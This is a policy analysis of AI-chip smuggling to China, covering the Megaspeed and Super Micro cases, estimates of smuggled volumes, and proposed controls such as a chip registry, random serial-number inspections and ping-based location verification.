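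Megaspeed, a much larger case, imported about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and press reports describe it as the largest importer in Southeast Asia. Kondi traced its ownership through a network of companies and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware identifies it as the former 7Road International, a state-linked Chinese gaming company, while Senator Cotton's office calls it a spin-off of a state-owned Chinese cloud company.

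The most direct evidence against Megaspeed is a mass balance. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that the company had imported at least 136,000 processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's own catalogue of its sites listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap is

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors

or 37 per cent of the imports. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not visited. Nvidia's catalogue provides an independent figure, as the estimate of mining capacity did for the Republic of Congo's diamonds, but a full answer would need records of stocks and resales that only Megaspeed and its customers have.

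According to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026), the Justice Department has a criminal investigation under way, and the Commerce Department has blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including three with Megaspeed in their name. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

### How many chips get through?

Estimates of the trade start from the known cases. Epoch AI lists 12 alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips. Because the chips vary widely in power, it also converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing speed. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which 252,000 come from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed.

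Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum, but Epoch AI is more careful. Courts have not confirmed most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI counts all $2.5 billion of purchases, or roughly 80,000 chips, but the only firm figure prosecutors have given for shipments to China is $510 million in spring 2025. At the same price per chip, that is about 16,000 chips.

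The December indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI counted some chips twice. Epoch AI counted Super Micro and Megaspeed separately because press reports suggested that Megaspeed bought from other suppliers, but the counts may overlap if the Super Micro defendants also diverted servers for Megaspeed. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents, because most smuggling probably goes undetected.

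Epoch AI estimates the undetected part in two ways. The first starts from the known diversions, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discount. The total then depends on the detection rate:

- At 80 per cent, it is 150,000 ÷ 0.80 = 187,500.
- At 25 per cent, it is 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000.
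- At 10 per cent, it is 150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000.

Epoch AI's own simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a central estimate of 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its middle value for the detection rate, about 25 per cent, is based on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

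The second method estimates the size of the Chinese market by multiplying the number of dealers by their yearly sales. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 a year. If dealers handle 82 per cent of the trade, as Epoch AI assumes, the total is about 146,000. The weakest input is sales per dealer, which is assumed to be anywhere from 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

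The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed this second method. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on CNAS's 2024 figure to estimate 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison and gives numbers of chips with 90 per cent ranges.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
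| 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

Tavenner cites more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, a number that probably comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. That estimate is the middle of a range whose high end is about five times its low end. The three estimates agree partly because they share methods and press reports, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement among three independent counts would.

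Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China but only 3 per cent of the world's. The range is narrower than either method's because Epoch AI averaged the two. If both methods overstate smuggling for the same reason, averaging them does not remove the error.

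### What Nvidia has said

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer contrasted this with reports of vendors openly selling H100s in Shenzhen and a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Huang's claim was already hard to defend, and each later indictment weakened it further.

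Huang's position changed over three days in December 2026. In a written statement to two House committees on 1 December, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. Hanson compared this with the statement Huang prepared for a Senate hearing on 3 December, in which Huang said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and left out the assurance about Nvidia's past compliance.

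Between the two statements, House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours behind closed doors. He admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. At the Senate hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he again maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

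These positions can be consistent, since a company can obey the law and still sell to a buyer who deceives it. It is still unclear what Nvidia knew and when. A Republican senator has asked for letters from the Commerce Department that would show what warnings Nvidia received. Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, also gives lawmakers a reason to doubt his judgement of this customer. The charge against the Taiwanese manager shows that prosecutors suspect one employee, but it doesn't show that the company approved.

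In November 2026, shortly before Huang testified, Nvidia announced a board committee on export controls and wider use of software meant to combat smuggling. Huang told senators that no company can stop smuggling alone. He is right that Nvidia cannot inspect every reseller's customers, but it had a catalogue of Megaspeed's equipment, and few others could compare the catalogue with the import figures.

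### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted processor can rent time on one in another country. This was generally lawful until November 2026, so Epoch AI's estimates leave it out. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott complained at the December hearing about reports that Chinese developers were renting time on chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

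Since 19 November 2026, a licence has been required to use advanced chips in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The same test applies to chip sales. It stops a Chinese firm from avoiding the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, provided the data centre identifies the parent.

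Rented computing power is in some ways easier to monitor than exported chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that cloud companies measure use to bill for it and can cut off a customer at once. It also reports that customers linked to China have hidden their identities behind intermediaries. The cloud company then has the same problem as a chip seller, because it has to rely on what the customer says about who will use the product.

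The word "significant" creates a second problem. If officials set the limit at 10,000 chips, a customer could rent 1,000 from each of ten providers and stay below it. Lowering the limit to 1,000 would catch that customer, but also many ordinary ones. Some experts whom Tang and Tran consulted made the same argument, while others replied that the largest AI training projects use so much more computing power than normal work that a well-chosen limit could still be narrow. Splitting a project between distant providers also makes it harder to run.

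Tighter rules on renting computing capacity may push some demand back towards smuggling, just as controls on one precursor chemical pushed traffickers towards another. Chinese firms that lose rented capacity in Malaysia can try to buy chips there through an intermediary. The new rule partly guards against this by requiring licences for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries.

### Selling H200s to China

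The list of chips that China may lawfully buy has changed several times. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In August it granted licences in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, but China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 BIS moved the much stronger H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

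The H20 restriction may have encouraged smuggling. The Financial Times found that $1 billion in smuggled chips arrived between April and July 2025, while the restriction was in force. But Nvidia's newer B200, the most sought-after model on the Chinese grey market, was also becoming available in those months, so the timing does not prove that the restriction increased smuggling.

The H200 policy allows a large legal trade. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that China could buy just under 1 million H200s under the shipment limit, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That total is also about twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. The H200s must pass through a US laboratory before they go to China, which lets the US government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

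Actual sales also depend on Beijing. By February 2026 China was reportedly approving imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also purchased domestic chips. The government wants Chinese companies to rely on domestic suppliers, so it may let in just enough H200s to cover shortages.

Licensed sales should reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but they also make smuggled chips harder to recognise. When China could not lawfully buy the H200, the presence of one in a Chinese data centre was itself evidence of diversion. Now an investigator also needs to know whether that chip was licensed, much as officials in the Central African Republic had to separate lawful diamonds from rebel ones after the ban became partial. Chips, unlike rough diamonds, have serial numbers that make this possible, but only if someone can read them. Tang and Tran warn that the licence conditions, including the ban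 on unauthorised remote users, will be hard to audit once the chips are in China.

The January policy still barred the newer Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300. According to Senator Cotton's office, a US official said the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. Buyers who want the most powerful processors therefore still have a reason to pay smugglers, even if they can buy H200s legally.

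## Which parts of these schemes would work for AI chips?

AI chips differ from diamonds and drug precursors in ways that mostly help an inspector.

| | Rough diamonds | Precursors | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Large mines and many thousands of small diggers | Many chemical firms; 1,200 firms hold licences in the EU alone | Fewer than two dozen plants |
| Trade in a year | 106 million carats into India alone (2025) | About 28,000 notified shipments (2024) | Millions of chips |
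| Value per kilogram | About $520,000 | About $1 for a bulk solvent, far more for specialised chemicals | About $20,000 for a finished card |
| Identity of each unit | None | At most a batch number | A unique number from the manufacturer |
| Consumed in use? | No, but cutting ends the certificate's coverage | Yes | No |
| Useful life | Indefinite | Until the reaction | A few years |
| Visibility of use | A ring reveals nothing about the mine | Low, in hidden laboratories | High for a large data centre, low for a few servers |

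The number of plants comes from a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, which also says that the numbers manufacturers put on chips are fairly hard to remove. The values per kilogram are rough. The diamond figure is the average price of India's imports, and the chip figure assumes a $25,000 H100 card that weighs 1.2 kilograms. On those assumptions, $1 million of rough diamonds weighs about 2 kilograms and $1 million of chips about 48. A smuggler could carry the diamonds in a small bag, but moving thousands of chips requires freight, which leaves records.

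Chips are easiest to track when they leave the factory, because a few plants make and number every unit. Officials can also count the same chips again a year after the sale. This is harder with diamonds and chemicals, because a polished stone no longer matches its certificate, and once a chemical has reacted, an inspector can check only the buyer's records.

### One registry at the factory gate

Each Kimberley Process government issues its own certificates, so smugglers can look for the laxest export office, as they did in Brazzaville. AI chips would need only one issuer. A proposed chip registry would record every AI chip's owner and location and be updated at each sale. BIS could start one by requiring two or three American companies to report each chip's number and first buyer. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied the idea of a US registry in 2024, found that Nvidia and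 AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers kept their chips and rented them out.

A list of first sales would add little, because Nvidia already knows its direct customers. Chips are usually diverted later, when one foreign company sells to another. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign firms report such a sale to the United States. BIS would have to expand the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off firms that did not report. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as American overreach.

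The threat would matter to a data centre that needs next year's chips, but not to a shell company that plans to disappear after one deal. The registry would still show the last owner who reported, and investigators could start there.

The registry itself would be cheap. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million, mostly for the one-time work of building the database.

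### Notice before shipment, with a reply

Exporters now need a licence to ship AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, so BIS should hear about those shipments before they leave. In precursor checks, the importing government also replies, and it can find out much more easily than BIS whether a buyer is genuine. An official in Kuala Lumpur could check that the company exists, that there is a data centre at its address and that the local utility has connected enough power.

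A similar system for AI chips would need an office in each importing country, a secure channel like PEN Online and a rule that holds each shipment until the office answers. CNAS suggested in 2023 that the United States encourage nine governments, including those of India, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, to run their own checks on buyers. BIS staff could train the officials, and the United States could offer trade benefits in return.

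No published estimate covers the cost of a reply system, but most of it would be staff time. If exporters sent 10,000 notices a year and each took two hours to check, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time officials. CNAS assumes that each American official costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the system would cost about $3.3 million a year, spread over several governments.

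The harder problem is that almost every government wants to keep precursors away from drug laboratories, but few care as much as Washington does about keeping chips out of China, and some make money from the trade. Taiwan and Singapore have charged people over diverted chips, so cooperation is possible, though in Singapore the charge was falsifying paperwork. Officials can also give an honest reply that is wrong. Megaspeed was a real company with real data centres, so an official who checked those facts would probably have approved its orders.

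### A ceiling on what a buyer can use

Unlike the ceilings for precursors, which often depend on the buyers' own figures, a ceiling for chips could rest on something the buyer does not control, the electricity supply. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts. A data centre with a 5-megawatt connection can therefore run at most

5,000 kW ÷ 10 kW = 500 servers, or 4,000 chips

and fewer once the cooling is running. If its owner orders 20,000, the seller has a reason to ask where the rest will go. The exporter could collect the power contract with the order, and BIS could confirm it with the utility. This would cost little compared with the price of the chips, although it would slow down companies whose buildings are not finished.

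A ceiling on orders based on a site's capacity will not catch a buyer who orders as many chips as the site can hold and then moves them elsewhere. Smugglers could also lease a large, empty data centre to justify their orders. The lease would make smuggling more expensive, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly handled $2.5 billion of servers and could have afforded it.

The US government has considered something similar. According to Fudan University, press reports in March 2026 described a draft BIS rule under which licensing would depend on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire. BIS withdrew the draft before issuing the rule. Nvidia has since gone further on its own. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, which buy its chips and rent out the computing power, for a list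 of their customers and the capacity each needs. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre runs late. Its motive is probably partly commercial, since demand exceeds supply, but the information would also be useful for export control.

A limit on rented computing power is already in force. According to Faisal, the November 2026 rule requires an overseas data centre to have a licence to serve Chinese companies above 12 million points of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 points each. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed a different measure, the total number of calculations a customer runs, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they bill. They wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient.

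### A mass balance for a reseller

Take an invented reseller in Kuala Lumpur that also runs a small data centre. An auditor draws up this account for one year.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 |
| Imports | 6,000 |
| **To account for** | **6,400** |
| Re-exported under licence | 500 |
| Sold to local customers | 3,800 |
| Installed in its own data centre | 1,200 |
| Reported as failed | 50 |
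| Closing stock | 350 |
| **Accounted for** | **5,900** |
| **Gap** | **500** |

At $25,000 each, the 500 missing chips are worth $12.5 million. An auditor tracking a chemical would know only the missing quantity, but the chip registry also lists the 500 serial numbers, so BIS could ask customs officers and repair shops to look out for them.

The auditor then asks the local customers how many chips they received, and their answers add up to 3,100. The reseller claimed to have sold them 3,800, so another 700 are missing. The reseller's books concealed this because a false sale balances the books as well as a real one. The total loss is 1,200 chips, or 19 per cent of the total shipped, and a single company's account would have revealed fewer than half of them. The registry has to record both sides of each sale, which is why reports from foreign buyers matter so much.

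Chips are easier to account for than diamonds because nobody has to estimate how many a factory made. Diamond output is estimated, and smuggled stones can go unnoticed within the margin of error. But clerks can still create false gaps in chip records, as they do with chemical weapons precursors. If a reseller records 3,800 chips and its customer records the 475 eight-chip servers that contain them, someone who compares the two numbers directly will conclude that 3,325 chips are missing. Recording serial numbers instead of quantities avoids this.

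A dishonest owner could also report working chips as broken. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5 per cent of data-centre chips fail each year, while Nvidia's specification for one model implied 0.92 per cent. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, those rates give 5,000 and 920 failures a year. If the lower rate is right, an owner could falsely report about 4,000 chips as broken and stay within the higher estimate. Requiring owners to return broken chips to the manufacturer would prevent most of this false reporting.

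Exporters could run these accounts for their own distributors, and BIS could check them. In 2025 CNAS recommended that sellers regularly audit distributors' sales data, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Avellar suggests a third possibility, independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. Private auditors would spare BIS much of the expense, but someone would have to make sure that companies did not choose their own auditors.

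### Drawing serial numbers at random

Inspectors do not have to find every chip to learn whether many have gone. If a share p of the chips on a registry is missing and inspectors draw n serial numbers at random, the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each draw has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a chip that is still in place. Multiplying that by itself n times gives the chance that every draw does, and the formula subtracts this from 1. With 2 per cent missing and 150 draws, the result is

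1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.048 = 0.952

or about 95 per cent. The size of the registry hardly matters, so 150 draws work about as well for a million chips as for 20,000.

CNAS turned the formula around to find how many inspections BIS would need. It assumed 1 million exported chips and wanted 90 per cent confidence of noticing if 10,000 of them, enough for a large AI training cluster, had gone missing:

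n = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.01) = 229

Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. If the stock grows to 10 million chips and the threshold stays at 10,000, the missing share falls to 0.1 per cent and the number of inspections needed rises to about 4,600 a year.

Larger diversions are far easier to detect. About 37 per cent of the processors Megaspeed imported were missing from Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites. An inspector who drew seven serial numbers at random from the import list would have had a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one chip that was not at a catalogued site. That would not have proved smuggling, because the chip might have been in a warehouse. But Megaspeed would have had to produce that particular chip, which is harder than explaining a discrepancy in the total.

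Checking a sample of chips is a much better way to detect losses than to measure them. If three of 150 sampled chips are missing, the best estimate of the share missing overall is 2 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per cent.

The method stops working if the owner picks the sample. Suppose a company should have 10,000 chips but has sold 200 of them to China. If the inspector lets it choose which 150 to show, it will choose from the 9,800 it still has, and the chance of detection falls from 95 per cent to zero. Advance notice has a similar effect if the owner has time to borrow chips or build replicas. Because of the replicas in the Super Micro case, inspectors also have to read each number from the working chip, not from a label.

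Concentrated diversion weakens the result in a different way. Imagine 1 million chips spread evenly over 1,000 sites, with 20,000 missing, all from 20 sites that have lost everything. Drawing 150 numbers from the whole registry still gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one. But those numbers would lie at well over 100 sites, and inspectors may prefer to visit ten and check 15 chips at each. The chance that at least one of the ten is a bad site is only

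1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

or 18 per cent, with the same 150 chips inspected. At 100 sites, the most a single officer could see in a year at two visits a week, it would be about 87 per cent. Real diversion does seem to be concentrated, since two cases account for most of the known total. Inspectors should therefore choose sites by risk as well as at random, and spend less time on large cloud companies with good records.

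CNAS proposed a way to avoid the travel. Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers and order the owners to post those chips to the nearest of 30 US commercial offices, with too little notice for a chip to be brought back from China. Staff would check the number, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. CNAS estimated the cost at about $11 million a year, or 2.4 per cent of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027.

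Salaries make up $9.9 million of that, so the first 500 inspections would cost about $22,000 each, nearly the price of a chip. At 5,000 inspections a year, each would cost about $2,400. The estimate includes enough staff for 30,000 inspections, but not the $200 that CNAS allows for postage and handling on each one. Adding that would bring the total to about $16.8 million at full capacity.

The burden on owners looked small in 2023. BIS would ask for one chip in 2,000 each year, while data centres already replaced perhaps 100 in 2,000 because of ordinary failures. The burden is greater for the newest equipment, because removing one processor from a liquid-cooled rack of 72 is harder than pulling out a card. Visiting the site or reading the chip's identity remotely would be more practical. Avellar considers site visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and notes that AI-generated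 footage could fool a video inspection.

### Shared incident reports

Governments use PICS to warn one another about seized precursors and suspicious shipments. A version for chips would hold the serial numbers of seized or missing processors, the names and directors of shell companies, and the forwarding agents they used. It would be more useful than PICS in one respect, because a customs officer could use the serial number on a smuggled chip to trace it through the registry to its last reported owner. It could run on a shared database with a small staff, so it would probably be one of the cheapest of these measures.

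American proposals have focused on reports to BIS. Under a 2025 Senate version of the Chip Security Act, licence holders would have had to promptly tell BIS about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The duty has since become weaker. A House committee's March 2026 version called for a rule that "includes" a duty to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of barred countries. By June 2026 the wording had changed to "may include".

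Companies may hesitate to report a diversion that exposes their own poor screening. Employees have less to lose if they can stay anonymous, and CNAS recommended in 2025 that sellers give them a way to report anonymously. Building, moving and setting up replicas of some 2,000 servers takes many people, and one call from any of them could have ended the alleged Super Micro scheme. If BIS shared reports with other governments, it would also have to decide how much to tell a country whose officials might warn the smugglers.

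### What became of the registry proposals

The idea of a chip registry reached a wide audience in 2023, when an Asterisk article by an Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, compared it to registries for cars, shares and nuclear material. The registry was meant to support safety rules for AI developers as well as export controls. The article left open whether a government, an international agency or an industry body should run it.

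CNAS's paper followed in October 2023, with export controls as its main purpose. CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, into China that year. It thought a determined effort could bring in thousands or tens of thousands a year, although some of its simulations reached hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 was 169,000. CNAS (2024) again asked BIS for a registry and random inspections in a February 2024 comment on the agency's new rules.

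Convergence Analysis predicted that year that the executive branch would probably act before a gridlocked Congress did, but Congress has come closer to acting. Members had already introduced the Chip Security Act by June 2025, when CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

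*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the bill offered in June for the annual defence bill, keeps the registry only as an option. The Commerce Department "may" keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and may demand the information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips. It must require a security mechanism, but could choose from a list that includes periodic site audits and, for chips that an American company controls, written assurances from that company. It could also waive the requirements if they harmed US competitiveness.

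*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, identified two weaknesses in the March version that remain in the June text. Audits are "periodic" but need not be random, so an owner may have time to prepare. The record is also optional, and without it the department would have no list from which to draw a sample.

The chip industry's trade group opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

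On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for proving a chip's identity and location. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS audits use the tool's records and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers pay nothing for it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement (*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, Voltgrid News, 2026).

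This is the closest thing to a working registry, but the seller owns it and it covers only part of the market. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 processors. The requirement also applies to companies that rent out computing power, but many smuggled chips pass through resellers that never switch them on.

In early December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed, and that the act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but the optional registry could still drop out of the final text.

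### Treaty drafts that start at the factory

Some campaigners want an international agreement to monitor chips from the moment they are made. A draft treaty, with notes from its drafters, is published on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a book that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI. The treaty is meant to limit dangerous AI development everywhere, not to keep chips from one country.

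The drafters argue that inspectors could watch production at a handful of points. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only two or three plants probably run the process used to make most AI processors. Two or three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors would follow the memory and logic chips through each later step up to the finished server. AI chips have large memory and specialised circuits, so inspectors could tell them from phone chips made in the same plants.

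Much as in the Kimberley Process, members could sell chips to one another, with a presumption of approval, but not to outsiders. Countries would have an incentive to join because they would gain access to chips from a few suppliers. The rules for chip-making machines would be stricter. Chips last only a few years, but a factory can produce them for many, so a country could join, build factories and then leave.

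The plan depends on China joining, and China already makes its own AI chips. Inspectors in Taiwan would see none of that output, and a treaty without China would work much like today's export controls. If monitoring fails or smuggling continues, the plan's fallback is a ban on all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants, if only to check that production had stopped.

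## Can location checks do what paper certificates could not?

When a buyer signs an end-use certificate, the exporting government has to trust the buyer's promise about what will happen to the goods. Location verification, meaning any method of confirming where an exported chip is, would let officials check part of that promise after the sale. The best-known method, ping-based location verification, estimates a chip's location from how long a signed message takes to travel between the chip and servers at known places. Some authors, including Avellar, call it delay-based location verification.

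### How a ping limits the distance

Suppose a data centre near Kuala Lumpur has bought 1,000 AI chips, and the seller wants to confirm that they are still there. The seller runs a trusted "landmark" server in the city. Each check has four steps:

1. The server sends a chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
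3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number stops anyone from replying with an old recording, and the signature stops another computer from answering in the chip's place.

The conversion in the last step relies on the speed of light. As *AI Compute Governance* explains, light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so

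maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server in Kuala Lumpur. This rules out China, because Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,900 km away. If someone had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

Real replies are slower than this, because cables don't run straight, routers add delay and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance, so a reply from a chip in the next street might show only that it is within 300 km. That is precise enough in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hanoi, which is about 130 km from the Chinese border, so only a reply within 1.3 milliseconds would rule out China. For chips close to such borders, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible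 AI Development* (2025) suggests timing signals sent over satellite links, though owners would probably have to install antennas and the operators would have to pay for satellite time.

The 200 km figure also assumes that the signal travels by fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean only that the chip is within 1,500 km. In the Kuala Lumpur example, that limit still excludes China.

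With several servers, the operator can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Operators can also make the estimate more precise by using the usual speed of messages on a route instead of the fastest possible speed. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a service built for a blockchain, not AI chips, reports locating computers to within 100 km over a large fraction of the area it covered. One of its two protocols stayed more than 95 per cent accurate when attackers made distances look longer than they were and most of the timing servers were honest. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says that pings can place an AI chip to within about 50 miles (80 km).

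These more precise estimates depend on normal network conditions, but the speed of light limits how far a chip can be from the server, whatever its owner does. That limit is often enough for export controls, because officials mainly need to know that a chip is not in China. The number of servers needed then depends on how many places buyers operate in, and hardly on how many chips they own.

### What a signed reply proves

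A signed reply proves that something holding a particular chip's key was within a certain distance of a server at a certain moment, which a paper certificate cannot do for a single diamond or a drum of solvent. The replica servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme could not have sent such a reply, because a replica without a working processor has no key.

Interfering with the message does not help a smuggler much, since it can slow a reply but not speed it up. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay enlarges the area where a chip could be, which is suspicious. If chips in one data centre normally reply in 5 milliseconds and 200 of them start taking 40 milliseconds, the operator can identify which chips to ask about.

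The chip's key is a weaker point. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key, and the reply would then no longer prove where the chip is. They propose recognising each chip by quirks in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and telling apart a million chips of the same model would be much harder.

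A ping also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a processor in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would return the same reply in both cases. Catching the second requires the cloud provider's customer records, which is why the November 2026 rule on remote access puts duties on data centres rather than on chips.

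Chips that are switched off or disconnected cannot reply to location pings. Avellar notes that pings give little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored, which is when many of the known diversions allegedly took place. An operator therefore needs a rule for missing replies. The notification system for drug precursors treats a missing reply as consent. For chips it would be safer to treat one as a reason to investigate, although many chips that don't reply will only be broken or packed away.

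### Five families of methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a report that compares pings with the alternatives. Feldgoise described the results in the interview with Tavenner. The team judged each method by four criteria, which are roughly that an outsider can confirm the result (verifiable), the result is close to the truth (accurate), a dishonest owner cannot easily fake it (secure) and the operator can repeat the check (repeatable).

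| Family | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Inspectors visit and examine the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspections | The owner posts chosen chips to an office | No |
| Video inspections | Inspectors look at the chips remotely | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the chips an owner has | No |
| Geolocation: satellite positioning (GPS) | Satellite signals locate the chip | No |
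| Geolocation: topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Geolocation: pings | Servers time a signed reply | Yes |

Every method that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Other work supports several of these verdicts. Avellar warns that AI-generated footage could fool a video inspection, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that pings are less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

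The verdict on mail-in inspections conflicts with CNAS's 2023 proposal, which relied on short notice to keep a smuggler from bringing a chip back from China in time. Short notice works only if couriers can't return the chip before the deadline, whereas a ping relies only on the fact that signals can't travel faster than light.

Physical inspections are secure only if the inspector chooses the chips and reads their identities from working hardware, because replicas could otherwise pass.

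CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. Two methods qualify today, and a third would if it were made secure. This approach is sensible because it sets a standard without tying the law to one technology.

### Why pings cost less

The CSET team compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

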